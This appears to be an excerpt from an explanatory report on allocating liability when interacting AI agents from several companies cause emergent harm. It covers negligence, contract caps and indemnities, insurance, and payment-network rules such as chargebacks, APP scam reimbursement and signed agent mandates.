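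For example, C could take a precaution that costs $40,000 and reduces expected harm by $100,000. If C bears a third of any loss, the precaution saves it only about $33,300, so C skips it, although society would be $60,000 better off if C took it. C would take the precaution only if its share were above 40%, and raising C's share would weaken A's or B's incentive to take precautions. Joint and several liability doesn't solve this, because C still ends up paying a third of the loss after contribution if everyone can pay.

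The companies could also bargain. A and B would together save about $66,700 from C's precaution, so they could afford to pay for it. But they can't make such a deal in advance if their agents first meet during the job. Another option is to drop the requirement that payments add up to the loss. If each of the three companies paid the full $900,000, with the tenant receiving $900,000 and the state keeping the rest, each would have the right incentive. But courts have no general power to order this, and it would give companies a strong reason to conceal harm.

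Insolvency makes the problem worse, since a company that can't pay has little to lose from further harm. *Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules* reports a laboratory experiment in which two firms could invest to reduce a harm they caused together. Limited funds led to underinvestment, and the better sharing rule depended on the firms' relative solvency. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when several parties can each reduce the harm from an agent, any party not exposed to liability has too little reason to do so. It gives the example of a person who is exposed to liability for approving an agent's last step, while the designer of the memory system that caused the error is not.

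### How a negligence standard can restore it

A negligence rule avoids Holmström's result because a court considers each company's conduct as well as the total loss. William Landes and Richard Posner made this argument for accidents with several wrongdoers in 1980, and Lewis Kornhauser and Richard Revesz developed it in *Sharing Damages among Multiple Tortfeasors* (1989).

Suppose courts regard C's $40,000 precaution as part of reasonable care, and A and B are already careful. If C skips the precaution, it is the only careless company and bears the whole $100,000 of expected harm. If C takes it, C pays $40,000 and owes nothing for any harm that still occurs, so it takes the precaution. The same reasoning applies to A and B, so each company has reason to be careful if it expects the others to be.

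Under a negligence rule, the companies pay nothing if they were all careful, and the tenant bears whatever loss remains. Their shares therefore don't have to add up to the loss, but the victim of an emergent harm gets nothing. Landes and Posner defended the old rule against contribution claims between wrongdoers. They reasoned that if the negligence standard already makes companies careful, such claims mostly add legal costs.

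Lando and Schweizer found a flaw in this reasoning for cases where either company's carelessness is enough to cause the harm. Suppose A and C could each take a $40,000 precaution, and both must do so to avert $100,000 of expected harm. If C expects A to be careless, its own precaution would achieve nothing, and the but-for test wouldn't make it liable for skipping it. If A expects the same of C, both stay careless. The sufficient-set test solves this problem by making both liable. If they split the loss equally, C would expect to pay $50,000 if it were careless and $40,000 if it were careful. Lando and Schweizer show that Shapley shares of the harm from careless acts also give the right incentives when companies act at the same time. The problem doesn't arise in the heating case, because any one of the companies could have prevented the harm.

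### Precautions that nobody can specify

All of this assumes that a court can decide what C should have done. It can do so for an obvious step, such as asking a person before shutting down heating in winter. It is much harder to decide how long C should have spent looking for unknown clashes with other companies' agents. If a court can't tell how much searching was reasonable, it can't call C careless for searching too little, and searching more doesn't reduce what C owes. If the court instead judges C by something easy to check, such as whether it ran a standard set of tests, C has reason to run those tests and stop there.

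The problem is partly temporary. Once a clash between agents has left one building cold, every maintenance company knows about it, and a court can require a precaution against it next time. But the first tenant still gets no compensation, and the companies that build the agents change them often enough to keep creating new clashes.

A legislature could make the companies pay whether or not they were careful. But then their shares would add up to the loss, and Holmström's problem would return. With three equal shares, C would skip any search that averted less than $3 of expected harm for each dollar it cost, and in a chain of ten companies the figure would be $10. This rule would still give companies a better incentive than negligence does to take precautions that no court can specify.

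## What contracts, liability caps and insurance change

Companies can agree in advance how to divide a loss, rather than leave it to a court, and can insure the share they keep. According to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026), the UK taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies in an AI supply chain, with negligence as the main fallback for people outside those contracts. But in the heating case, the companies negotiated nothing with each other, and the tenant signed only a lease.

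Suppose a court orders the landlord to pay the tenant the $900,000 because the landlord owed the tenant a duty it couldn't delegate. The landlord now wants to recover the money from the companies, starting with A under their contract.

### How to read an AI contract

The landlord's lawyer would first look for a warranty, which is a promise about the product. OpenAI's services agreement, published in May 2025, has a typical warranty that the service will match its documentation in all material respects. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, in force since June 2025 according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, provide the service "as is". Neither approach helps with emergent harm, because if an agent met its specification, its supplier has probably broken no promise about its quality.

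An indemnity is more promising because it can apply even if nobody broke the contract. The lawyer has to check which claims trigger it, what it excludes and who controls the defence. Anthropic's indemnity covers only third-party claims that the customer's paid use of the service, or its output, violates intellectual property rights, so it would not cover a tenant's injury claim. For claims it does cover, Anthropic would choose the lawyers and the strategy, but the customer could reject a settlement that made it admit wrongdoing. The landlord would want the same right, since A might be tempted to settle by conceding that the landlord should have noticed the cold.

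A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other. Anthropic's cap is the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and it applies even to claims for negligence and strict product liability. The terms also rule out recovery of lost profits. Anthropic's indemnity is an exception to the cap, known as a carve-out, and OpenAI's 2025 agreement also carves out gross negligence and wilful misconduct. The landlord would struggle to prove either against a company whose agent worked as designed.

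Contracts also differ in what the parties must do after a claim. Anthropic's terms require prompt notice and reasonable cooperation, and a customer can lose its indemnity if its failure to provide them seriously harms the defence. Under OpenAI's 2023 *Business terms*, cooperation expressly included preserving and sharing the relevant inputs and outputs. The 2025 agreement requires only reasonable cooperation, which is worse for anyone who will need a trace. A contract for agents should specify which logs to keep and for how long. Under the European Union's directive, a victim has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, far longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs.

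### What the published terms cover

The large AI companies publish standard terms, though big customers may negotiate better ones. Google Cloud's *Service terms* and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, both have sections on agents. Amazon's cloud company AWS publishes a standard contract that sellers on its marketplace can use.

| Terms | What they promise the customer | Limit | Effect of combining products |
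|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2025 | Indemnity for intellectual property claims | 12 months' fees; indemnity uncapped | No indemnity to the extent that the claim arises from the combination |
| OpenAI, service terms of November 2026 and agreement of May 2025 | Match with documentation; indemnity for intellectual property claims | 12 months' fees; indemnity uncapped | No indemnity for output used in combination with others' products |
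| Google Cloud, 2026 | Indemnity for intellectual property claims over outputs and training data | Set in a separate main agreement | No liability or indemnity for third-party services |
| AWS Marketplace standard contract, November 2023 | Match with documentation | Usually a correction or a refund | No warranty for problems caused by combinations outside the listing or documentation |

None of these promises would help the landlord pay for the tenant's injury, because they cover customers against copyright suits. The exclusions for combinations make even that coverage doubtful for agents, since much of what agents do involves other companies' software. Anthropic withdraws its indemnity only to the extent that the combination gave rise to the claim. OpenAI's exclusion is stricter, because its indemnity for outputs doesn't apply at all once the customer has used the output with another company's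 product.

Google's and OpenAI's terms make customers responsible for what agents do. Google makes the customer "solely responsible" for an agent's actions, for deciding whether it suits the job and for supervising it. Google also states that an agent's actions are not "Generated Output", so the indemnity for outputs can't cover them. Google Cloud dates its first terms for agents to April 2025. OpenAI's users are responsible for the actions and purchases of its agents, which it calls dots, and they use third-party apps at their own risk.

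Some indemnities cover physical harm, but they tend to protect the model developer. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a business that builds an application on OpenAI's models must cover claims against OpenAI related to that application, and the cap doesn't limit this duty. If A built its agent on one of those models and the tenant sued OpenAI, A could have to pay OpenAI's legal fees and any damages. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* reports that the current agreement, dated 1 January 2026, keeps the 12-month cap and the intellectual property indemnity. Google's customers must also indemnify it for certain breaches, and ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms* found that Google extended this duty in October 2026 to breaches involving AI agents.

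Marketplaces mostly stay out of disputes. AWS began selling other companies' agents in July 2025, and buyers can look for listings that support A2A (Pollock, 2025, *AWS Marketplace to offer AI agents and tools from AWS Partners*). But AWS is not a party to the contracts between buyers and sellers, and its seller terms disclaim responsibility for their disputes. If C sold its agent there under the standard contract and advertised A2A support, a buyer could argue that C offered the agent for use with other agents, so the warranty still applies. C might reply that the contract forbids uses where a failure could cause severe physical damage, though it is unclear whether that includes a boiler in January.

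OpenAI offers even less to merchants whose products appear in ChatGPT. Its *Merchant feed terms of service* cap its liability to a merchant at $1,000 and require the merchant to indemnify OpenAI.

### The heating case with two caps

Under its contract with A, the landlord can recover at most $50,000. A's contract with C has a cap of $24,000, which is a year of fees at $2,000 a month. Nobody has a contract with B. If these caps also apply to claims for contribution, and the landlord can't recover more from C by claiming against it directly, the loss is divided as follows.

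| Party | Pays | Recovers | Bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | $900,000 to the tenant | $50,000 from A | $850,000 |
| A | $50,000 to the landlord | $24,000 from C | $26,000 |
| C | $24,000 to A | Nothing | $24,000 |
| B | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The landlord bears 94% of the loss, although it knew the least about the agents. A higher cap in A's contract with C wouldn't help the landlord. If C's cap were $500,000, A would recover its full $50,000 from C, but the landlord would still bear $850,000.

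The result depends heavily on the assumption about contribution. The landlord never agreed to C's terms, so a court might let it claim from C directly. Suppose the court considers the landlord 40% responsible and A and C 30% each. C would then owe the landlord $270,000, A would pay its capped $50,000, and the landlord would bear the remaining $580,000. The outcome may depend largely on whom A's agent was acting for when it accepted C's terms. If it was acting for the landlord, C's cap would probably bind the landlord too.

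Caps also weaken the incentive to be careful. If C can lose at most $24,000 from an accident like this, a $40,000 precaution pays for itself only if it prevents at least two such accidents.

### A clause for harm from interactions

The landlord could ask A for an indemnity that covers this kind of harm. A short version might read:

> A will defend the landlord against any third party's claim for injury, property damage or lost trade if A's agent, or any agent it recruited, helped to cause the loss, even if every agent met its specification. A will pay the judgment or settlement, up to $1 million per event, and no other cap in this contract applies. A may pay less to the extent that the landlord caused the loss by ignoring an alert or changing a safety limit. A controls the defence, but may not admit fault on the landlord's behalf without the landlord's consent. Both parties will keep full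 logs for four years and share them within 14 days of a claim.

Under the first line, an agent's involvement is enough to trigger the clause. If the clause applied only when A was negligent or its agent was defective, the landlord would have to argue about fault, which it wants to avoid. The words "or any agent it recruited" matter because nobody has a contract with B, and only A could set rules for choosing partners. "Defend" obliges A to pay the lawyers from the start, even if the claim fails.

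The second line prevents A from arguing that the parties meant to cover only malfunctions. The third makes an exception to the $50,000 cap and sets a higher limit. A fuller contract would define "event". The fourth gives the landlord a reason to respond to alarms. The fifth lets A run the case, because A is paying, but prevents it from sacrificing the landlord's reputation. The last line keeps the evidence available for a year longer than the directive's three-year period, provided the victim knows early whom to sue.

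With this clause, the landlord would recover its full $900,000, with A bearing $876,000 and C still bearing $24,000. A would want to be paid for taking on the extra $850,000. If such an injury occurs in 1 building in 10,000 each winter, the clause costs A an average of $85 per building each winter, plus overheads. That seems affordable for the landlord of a block of flats. But a small builder might not survive a single claim, so the landlord should also require A to carry insurance.

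A would probably ask C for a similar promise. C could reasonably refuse to cover every agent that A's software might find, and offer instead to cover harm caused by its own agent's actions. That narrower promise would still cover the heating case, because C's agent took the boiler out of service.

### When the agents have no contract

B's tariff agent answers anyone who asks for a price. It showed A's agent no terms, asked for no payment and opened no account. A's agent just used the answer, so neither company promised the other anything about what would happen if the building went cold.

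The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that almost every American state has adopted, allows two companies' programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. But a company generally still needs notice of the terms to be bound by them. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio's software collected data every day from Register.com, which attached its conditions to each reply. A federal appeals court held Verio to those conditions because Verio knew about them and kept collecting the data. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), the same court refused to hold people to terms they would have seen only by scrolling past the download button.

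Agents that meet only for a single job look more like the users in *Specht*. An agent might read a page of terms in a second, though, and a court would then have to decide whether its company had notice of them. The standard A2A card has no field for liability terms.

A protocol could have each agent's card link to a numbered set of standard terms and include a hash, so that nobody could change the text unnoticed. The deployer would set minimum conditions, such as $1 million of cover for injury before any agent may touch heating equipment. The calling agent would refuse the handoff if the terms didn't meet those conditions. Otherwise both agents would sign an acceptance and attach it to the task's identifier, so the trace would contain the contract as well as the messages. Good standard terms would at least name the legal entity, the records it must keep, its cap for injuries and its insurer.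 However, deployers who want cheap service might set their minimum conditions to zero.

The terms should also name one place to resolve disputes. Anthropic's terms require arbitration in Dublin or San Francisco, depending on where the customer is based, and OpenAI's 2025 agreement also requires arbitration. A chain of such contracts could lead to several private hearings about the same boiler, each with a different finding.

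Separate contracts don't scale well either. If *n* companies each need a contract with every other, they need

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

contracts. That is 3 for three companies but 499,500 for a thousand. With a multi-party agreement, each company signs once and owes its promises to all the other members.

Contractors on a British offshore oil or gas platform often have contracts with its operator but none with each other. Since the early 2000s, they have been able to sign a shared deed under which each bears the cost of injuries to its own staff and damage to its own property, even if another signatory was careless. This removes most arguments about fault and lets each company insure the risks it knows best. Companies that build or deploy AI agents could use the same arrangement for damage to their own equipment and data.

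The tenant doesn't work for any of the companies, so the agreement would need another rule for outsiders. If it assigned tenants to their landlord, in the way the deed assigns workers to their employer, the landlord would bear the entire $900,000. A better rule might assign outsiders to the company whose agent chose the others, or share their losses among all the members involved. (Card networks have had to write rules of this sort for losses among banks and shops.)

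### What a contract cannot change

A contract between companies doesn't bind the tenant. If the tenant sues C instead of the landlord and proves negligence, C owes the full $900,000 regardless of its contract with A. C might then try to recover from A, but if the $24,000 cap works in both directions, as Anthropic's does, C would still bear $876,000 before any claim against the landlord. A small builder that relies on its cap could therefore pay either $24,000 or many times as much for the same accident, depending on whom the tenant sues.

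Article 15 of the EU directive goes further and bars both contracts and national law from limiting or excluding a company's liability to the injured person under the directive. If A's heating app had asked the tenant to accept a $100 limit before adjusting a thermostat, the limit would have no effect on a claim for a defective product. Someone who has taken over the victim's rights, such as a health insurer that paid the hospital bills, can also bring the claim under the directive. Article 15 doesn't prevent the companies from capping what they owe each other.

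Article 12(2) even protects one such arrangement, in which a manufacturer waives its right to recover from a small firm whose software it built into its product. The EU defines a small firm as one with fewer than 50 staff and annual turnover or assets of no more than €10 million. The firm must meet this definition when it puts its software on the market, so a start-up keeps the waiver if it grows later. Partner and linked companies count towards the limits, so a large group can't obtain a waiver by launching software through a tiny subsidiary.

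The waiver protects C only if the tenant collects from A. A small builder would therefore also need an indemnity from A, in case the tenant collects from the builder instead.

English law similarly treats limits on a victim's claim differently from agreements between companies about who bears the loss. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 stops a business from using a contract to limit its liability for injury caused by negligence. In *Thompson v T Lohan (Plant Hire)* (1987), a company hired out an excavator with a driver, whose negligence killed a man. The Court of Appeal let the company pass the cost on to the firm that had hired the machine, because the victim's widow would be compensated either way. A court would probably uphold the cap in the landlord's contract with A for the same reason, although it could still consider whether the cap was reasonable if it was a standard term.

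### Whether the insurance covers AI

The landlord will probably turn to its liability insurer for the remaining $850,000. Many older policies don't mention AI but may still pay for injuries it causes, which insurers call "silent" cover. Insurers have begun to remove this cover. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has offered optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. One excludes bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley went further in 2025 with an "absolute" exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI by anyone, for some policies covering directors and professional services.

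The heating agents run on language models, so an exclusion for injuries arising from generative AI might well apply to them, but the landlord could argue that the injury arose from a cold building and a missing alarm. It would be better to settle the question with the insurer before winter, particularly as the landlord may not know that its boiler contractor now uses an agent.

Other insurers sell affirmative cover, which expressly includes AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays for certain losses when an AI system performs worse than it did at first. A decline in performance is sensible to insure because it is measurable, but no agent in the heating case performed worse than before. A buyer worried about interactions between agents needs cover for injuries that an agent helps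 to cause, whether or not that agent malfunctions. Clyde & Co expect businesses to combine separate AI policies with additions to their existing ones.

Some insurance cover depends on certification. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, developed a standard for agents called AIUC-1 and arranges insurance for companies whose agents pass an audit against it. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs announced cover on this basis in February 2026. An insurer that pays for failures has reason to test for them, and can charge careful builders less. However, all three heating agents would probably have passed an audit that tested each one separately. To catch this kind of failure, the audit would have to include situations such as another controller having turned down the boiler.

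A's generous indemnity could also create a gap in its insurance. Liability policies often exclude duties that a company owes only because of a contract, though many make exceptions. If nobody was negligent, A would owe the landlord $900,000 only because of its promise, and its insurer might refuse to pay. A should show the clause to its insurer before signing.

### Several policies and many claims

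Each company's policy covers only that company's liability. If the landlord's insurer pays the $850,000, it usually takes over the landlord's rights against others (subrogation). But those rights are no better than the landlord's were, so A's cap still applies. A's $26,000 and C's $24,000 may fall below their policies' deductibles, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays. In that case the landlord's insurer pays nearly everything, and the insurers of the companies that designed the agents pay nothing.

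Indemnities can reverse this. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, the operators paid the victims' families and recovered the money from their own insurers. In *Caledonia North Sea v British Telecommunications* (2002), the House of Lords held that contractors still had to indemnify the operators for claims over the contractors' own workers, even though insurers had covered the operators' losses. With the clause above, the landlord's insurer could likewise recover from A. Clyde & Co expect AI to complicate such recovery claims because so many companies take part in one system.

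Insurers worry more about a single design that fails in many places at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 buildings, each with a 1% chance of a $20,000 loss in any year. The expected cost is $200,000 a year. If the losses are independent, claims will total more than $400,000 in fewer than one year in 500. If every building uses the same agent and they all fail together, the average is still $200,000, but the insurer owes $20 million in one year out of 100. It has to hold far more capital to cover that, so it charges higher premiums or limits how many customers of one agent it will accept.

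The wording of an insurance policy can affect the payout as much as the size of the loss does. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers and the leaseholder of the World Trade Center disputed whether the two plane strikes were one insured occurrence or two. Each occurrence was covered for $3.5 billion. In 2004, two juries reached different answers for different groups of insurers, largely because the insurers had agreed to different definitions of "occurrence".

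The same question will arise with agents. Suppose C's agent leaves 400 buildings cold one night, and C's policy has a $50,000 deductible and a $5 million limit per event.

| C's liability per building | If each building is a separate event | If the night is one event |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | Insurer pays nothing | Insurer pays $5 million |
| $900,000 | Insurer pays $340 million, unless an annual limit applies | Insurer pays $5 million |

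C wants the night to count as one event if there were many small losses, but as 400 events if there were many large ones. Most policies have an annual limit that would prevent a payout of the full $340 million, so the victims of a widespread failure might have to share a few million dollars. Lawyers could also argue about what the common cause was. C's rule about idle boilers was the same everywhere, but the price signals, the readings and the other companies' agents may have differed from building to building.

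## How payment networks allocate losses between firms

A card network gives all its members one rulebook, which assigns most losses without an inquiry into who was careless. A shop in Ohio and a bank in Portugal have probably never signed a contract with each other, but if one of the bank's customers disputes a payment to the shop, both can look up which of them pays. Companies whose agents interact for a single job could in principle use a similar rulebook.

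Visa's (2024) rulebook covers disputes, arbitration and penalties for members that break the rules. The rules apply to Visa's "financial institution clients", mostly banks, and to merchants through their contracts with those banks.

### One disputed card payment

Suppose the tenant orders a $200 electric heater online after the boiler fails, and the shop sends a fan instead. The dispute involves the tenant, the shop, the issuer (the bank that supplied the tenant's card), the acquirer (the bank that handles card payments for the shop) and the network (Visa, which connects the two banks).

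1. The tenant asks the shop for a refund, hears nothing and complains to the issuer. Visa generally allows 120 days for this.
2. The issuer chooses a reason code for the type of complaint. Code 13.3 covers goods that are not as described. If a thief had used the card online, the code would be 10.4.
3. The issuer credits the tenant and sends the dispute through the network, which takes $200 back from the acquirer. This reversal is a chargeback. The acquirer then takes the $200 and a fee from the shop.
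4. The shop can accept the loss or contest it, usually within 30 days. The evidence it needs depends on the reason code. Here it might send the original listing and a photograph of the packed box.
5. If the issuer still sides with the tenant, the banks exchange another round of arguments, usually with 30 days for each reply.
6. If they still disagree, either bank can ask Visa to arbitrate. Visa decides from the documents, and the losing bank pays the $200 and several hundred dollars in fees.

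Few firms would risk arbitration fees over a $200 heater, so most disputes end long before that stage. A shop that misses a deadline in the dispute loses even if it sent the right item and its warehouse took reasonable care.

If the shop is insolvent, the acquirer bears the loss, according to *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, which sells dispute software to merchants. In the earlier example, B became insolvent and could not pay its $270,000 share. In a card network, a bank would have had to vouch for B before B could join, and that bank would pay B's share.

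Networks also watch for merchants that cause too many disputes. In the US and the EU, Visa flags a merchant when fraud reports and disputes reach 1.5% of its online Visa sales and total at least 1,500 a month. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's briefing, warns that merchants with high chargeback rates risk penalties or the loss of their card processing. A shop therefore has good reason to fix a careless warehouse even if no one investigates it. However, chargebacks will cost $36.9 billion worldwide in 2026, according to a forecast by Mastercard and Datos Insights cited by Chargeflow.

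### The chip-card liability shift

Until 2015, if a criminal in the US copied the magnetic stripe on a card and used the copy in a shop, the bank that issued the card normally bore the loss. Chip cards are much harder to copy because the chip produces a new code for each payment, but this only helps if the shop's terminal can read chips. Shops had little reason to buy new terminals because the banks bore the losses that these would prevent.

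On 1 October 2015 the main card networks moved the loss to the side with the weaker technology. If a criminal copied a chip card and used the copy at a terminal that couldn't read chips, the acquirer now paid, and usually passed the cost on to the shop. If the terminal could read chips, or the bank had never put a chip in the card, the issuer still paid. (Petrol pumps, which are expensive to replace, had until April 2021.)

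A shop might have $3,000 of counterfeit fraud a year that a $500 terminal would stop. Buying the terminal would have cost the shop $500 and saved it nothing under the old rule, but under the new rule it leaves the shop $2,500 better off in the first year.

According to Visa, the number of US merchant locations that accepted chip cards rose from 392,000 in September 2015 to about 3.7 million in 2019. Visa also reported that by March 2019, counterfeit fraud at merchants that had upgraded was 87% lower than in September 2015. Both figures come from a network that wrote the liability rule. Chips also prevent counterfeiting whoever bears the loss, so the liability shift probably changed how quickly shops installed the terminals.

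Some of the fraud seems to have moved to remote payments. The Federal Reserve estimated that in-person card fraud fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Online shopping was growing anyway, so the shift can't explain the whole increase.

Merchants had no vote on the rule. In *B&R Supermarket v. Visa*, they argued that the networks had illegally coordinated the change, and that they were paying for fraud while waiting for certification of chip terminals they had already bought. Visa and Mastercard later agreed to pay almost $200 million to settle. Whoever writes a network's rules can push losses onto businesses that depend too heavily on the network to leave, and small agent builders could easily end up in that position.

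### The UK's rule for bank-transfer scams

In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a criminal tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. UK consumers lost £460 million this way in 2023. The sending bank follows its customer's instruction and the receiving bank credits the account named in it, so both banks may have worked as designed, much like the agents in the heating case.

Since 7 October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator has required the sending bank to repay victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams and the receiving bank to refund the sending bank half. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, sets out the main terms. The sending bank has five business days to pay, though it can take longer if it needs more information. It may deduct an excess of up to £100 and doesn't have to pay more than £85,000 per claim.

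For a £10,000 scam, the victim therefore receives

£10,000 − £100 = £9,900

and each bank bears £4,950. If the victim was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to resist, the bank can't deduct the excess, so the victim receives £10,000 and each bank bears £5,000. If the loss were £100,000, the banks could leave the victim £15,000 short.

Banks can refuse to reimburse a customer who ignored warnings or was otherwise too careless, unless the customer was vulnerable. The rule also excludes international payments, payments to crypto exchanges, most transfers between a customer's own accounts and ordinary disputes about goods. The receiving bank can't avoid paying its half of the reimbursement by proving that it checked its account holder properly.

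In July, the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reported that victims had recovered £316 million by the end of March, or 88% of the money lost in qualifying claims. Banks closed 82% of claims within five business days and rejected 3% because the customer had taken too little care. Frontier Economics, which also counted scams outside the rule, found that the share of losses reimbursed rose from 54% to 65%. Rates at individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because the firms recorded scams differently.

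Frontier Economics also found that the monthly value of these scams was about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. But fraud fell most at the firms where it had been highest, as one would expect if the rule caused the drop. Receiving banks had generally paid nothing before, so bearing half the loss gives them a much stronger incentive to take care, though not the full incentive.

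The evaluation estimates the firms' extra costs at £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Two less certain effects could together cancel out that benefit. If scams that victims have yet to report fell by as much as the others, the benefit grows by £18 million. International scams, which the rule doesn't cover, rose by £39 million. If the rule caused all of that rise, the net result with both effects included is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still expects a positive result, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule.

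The banks' trade body, UK Finance, objects that the evaluation undercounts romance and investment scams, which victims often take months or years to notice. The evidence that victims get more of their money back is therefore stronger than the evidence that total fraud fell. Some of those Frontier Economics consulted complained that online platforms and telecoms companies, where much of the fraud begins, pay nothing under the rule.

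### What a signed mandate records

Agents that shop for people create a new kind of dispute, in which the payment was genuine but the agent bought something its user didn't want. Settling it requires knowing what the user authorised. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 firms, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The current version, described in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, relies on signed records called mandates.

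Suppose the tenant tells a shopping agent to buy a heater for the bedroom for up to $200, and then goes to work.

1. The agent turns the request into constraints, such as one electric heater, at most $200, by Friday. A screen that runs on ordinary code, with no language model involved, shows them to the tenant for approval.
2. The approval produces two signed "open" mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. Both include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
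3. The agent finds a heater, and the shop signs the exact contents and price of the order.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates tied to that order by its hash.
5. The firm that supplies the card details checks the payment against the tenant's constraints and releases the details to the agent.
6. The shop checks the order in the same way, and its payment processor handles the payment. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

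In a dispute, an examiner recomputes the hashes and checks that the mandates and receipts belong together. This can prove that the tenant allowed a $200 heater and that the agent ordered one. But every check still passes if the heater is too weak for the room and the tenant never mentioned power.

AP2 doesn't specify how to resolve a dispute with this evidence. The current version also doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so an agent that recruits others can't yet use AP2 to pass them a mandate. The tenant's original instruction is most likely to get lost in these handoffs.

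*The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, describes the three parts of Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol. One signature proves that Visa has approved the agent, an identity record links the agent to a known customer, and a second signature covers the payment details. Mastercard's Agent Pay issues card credentials tied to a registered agent and records what the buyer meant to buy. According to Chargeflow, Google and Mastercard contributed AP2 and Mastercard's method for storing proof of consent to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, for joint work in May 2026.

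### When an agent buys the wrong thing

In the US, who bears the loss depends first on how the tenant paid. Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. Goodwin explains that if a consumer gives an agent their credentials, the law presumes that the consumer authorised the agent's payments, even if they went beyond what the consumer intended. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) warns that consumers may therefore have to pay for their agents' mistakes. Regulators haven't yet applied these rules to AI agents, so this remains an interpretation.

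Regulation Z, which covers consumer credit cards, treats a payment as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. That probably covers payments made by most shopping agents. But a cardholder can also dispute goods that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, which gives a customer who is unhappy with the agent's choice a reason to blame the delivery. Goodwin expects the merchant to bear the loss in practice.

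Businesses have less protection. If the landlord's agent paid a supplier by bank transfer and the bank followed the agreed security procedure in good faith, the landlord would generally have to honour the payment even if it was unauthorised.

Chargeflow reports that a new clause in Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 makes the cardholder responsible for any action by a registered agent provider, as if the cardholder had made the payment. The agent must buy within the cardholder's criteria, and Visa can disqualify a provider. But Visa created no separate dispute procedure for agents, and TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This* found no reason code for them in Mastercard's May 2026 guide.

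Visa's clause probably makes it harder for customers to argue that they never authorised a payment, without affecting their other complaints. A customer who orders a heater and receives a fan can dispute the payment, and should still be able to if an agent placed the order. If the right heater arrives but was a poor choice, the customer ought to lose against the shop and would have to claim against the agent's provider under their contract.

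The current position looks roughly like this:

| Situation | Who bears the loss by default |
|---|---|
| Cardholder denies authorising a verified agent that used a network token | Usually the issuer |
| Cardholder denies authorising an agent that entered ordinary card details | The merchant |
| Cardholder accepts that the agent acted but complains about the item | The merchant, unless it can show that the order matched the mandate and the listing |
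| A registered agent makes a mistake with an American Express card | American Express protects eligible cardholders; it has not said what merchants pay |
| The agent paid with a stablecoin | The buyer, since there is no chargeback |

No network rule makes the agent's provider pay for a loss, although the provider designed the software that made the choice. Suresh, Worldpay's head of agentic commerce, argues in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that fraud is "reasonably well handled" and that the hard cases are when an agent misunderstood its user. Visa has written that purchases with no human present need new liability frameworks.

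Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a flight with a one-hour connection, during which the passenger has to clear customs and recheck their bags. The booking meets every condition the passenger set, but the passenger can argue that the ticket had to be usable. The passenger, the airline and the agent's provider all did roughly what they had promised, so this is a small emergent harm. A mandate wouldn't settle who should pay for it.

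One way around the problem is to ask the user to approve each purchase. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, requires a biometric check for each purchase and a new approval if an important detail changes. This makes it hard for the user to deny having consented, but the user has to be available whenever the agent finds something to buy. Under its terms, OpenAI won't decide or fund chargebacks unless the law requires it to.

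British law is also unsettled. Malcolm Dowden, an AI lawyer at Pinsent Masons, sees the main difficulty as deciding when an agent has exceeded the payer's authority. The 2017 payment regulations have separate relevant provisions on consent, on following the card issuer's terms and on liability for unauthorised payments. In *Modernising payment services regulation*, a consultation that closed in October 2026, HM Treasury asked whether those rules need to change for agents, according to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* Chargeflow reports that the Treasury had not responded by mid-November. The scam rule wouldn't help a consumer whose agent merely chose badly, and it is unclear whether it would help if a criminal deceived the agent instead of the consumer.

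The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, would let consumers choose whether to confirm every contract an agent makes or only those within set limits, but it would not allocate chargebacks.

### How well the analogy fits agents

Payment networks can divide losses by rule because they control who takes part. Every merchant has an acquirer that has agreed to the network's rules. By contrast, any company can publish an A2A card at its own web address without anyone vouching for it. A marketplace for building agents could require members to sign a rulebook and find a financial sponsor. The Consumer Bankers Association suggests similar private rules for everyone involved in agents' payments, including developers.

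Loss allocation also works only if members stay in the network. FBT Gibbons describes x402, a Coinbase protocol that lets agents pay in stablecoins, with no right to reverse a payment. An agent told to find the lowest price might well choose x402, because the seller avoids the fees that help fund card protection and can charge less. A maintenance agent outside a protected marketplace could undercut C in the same way.

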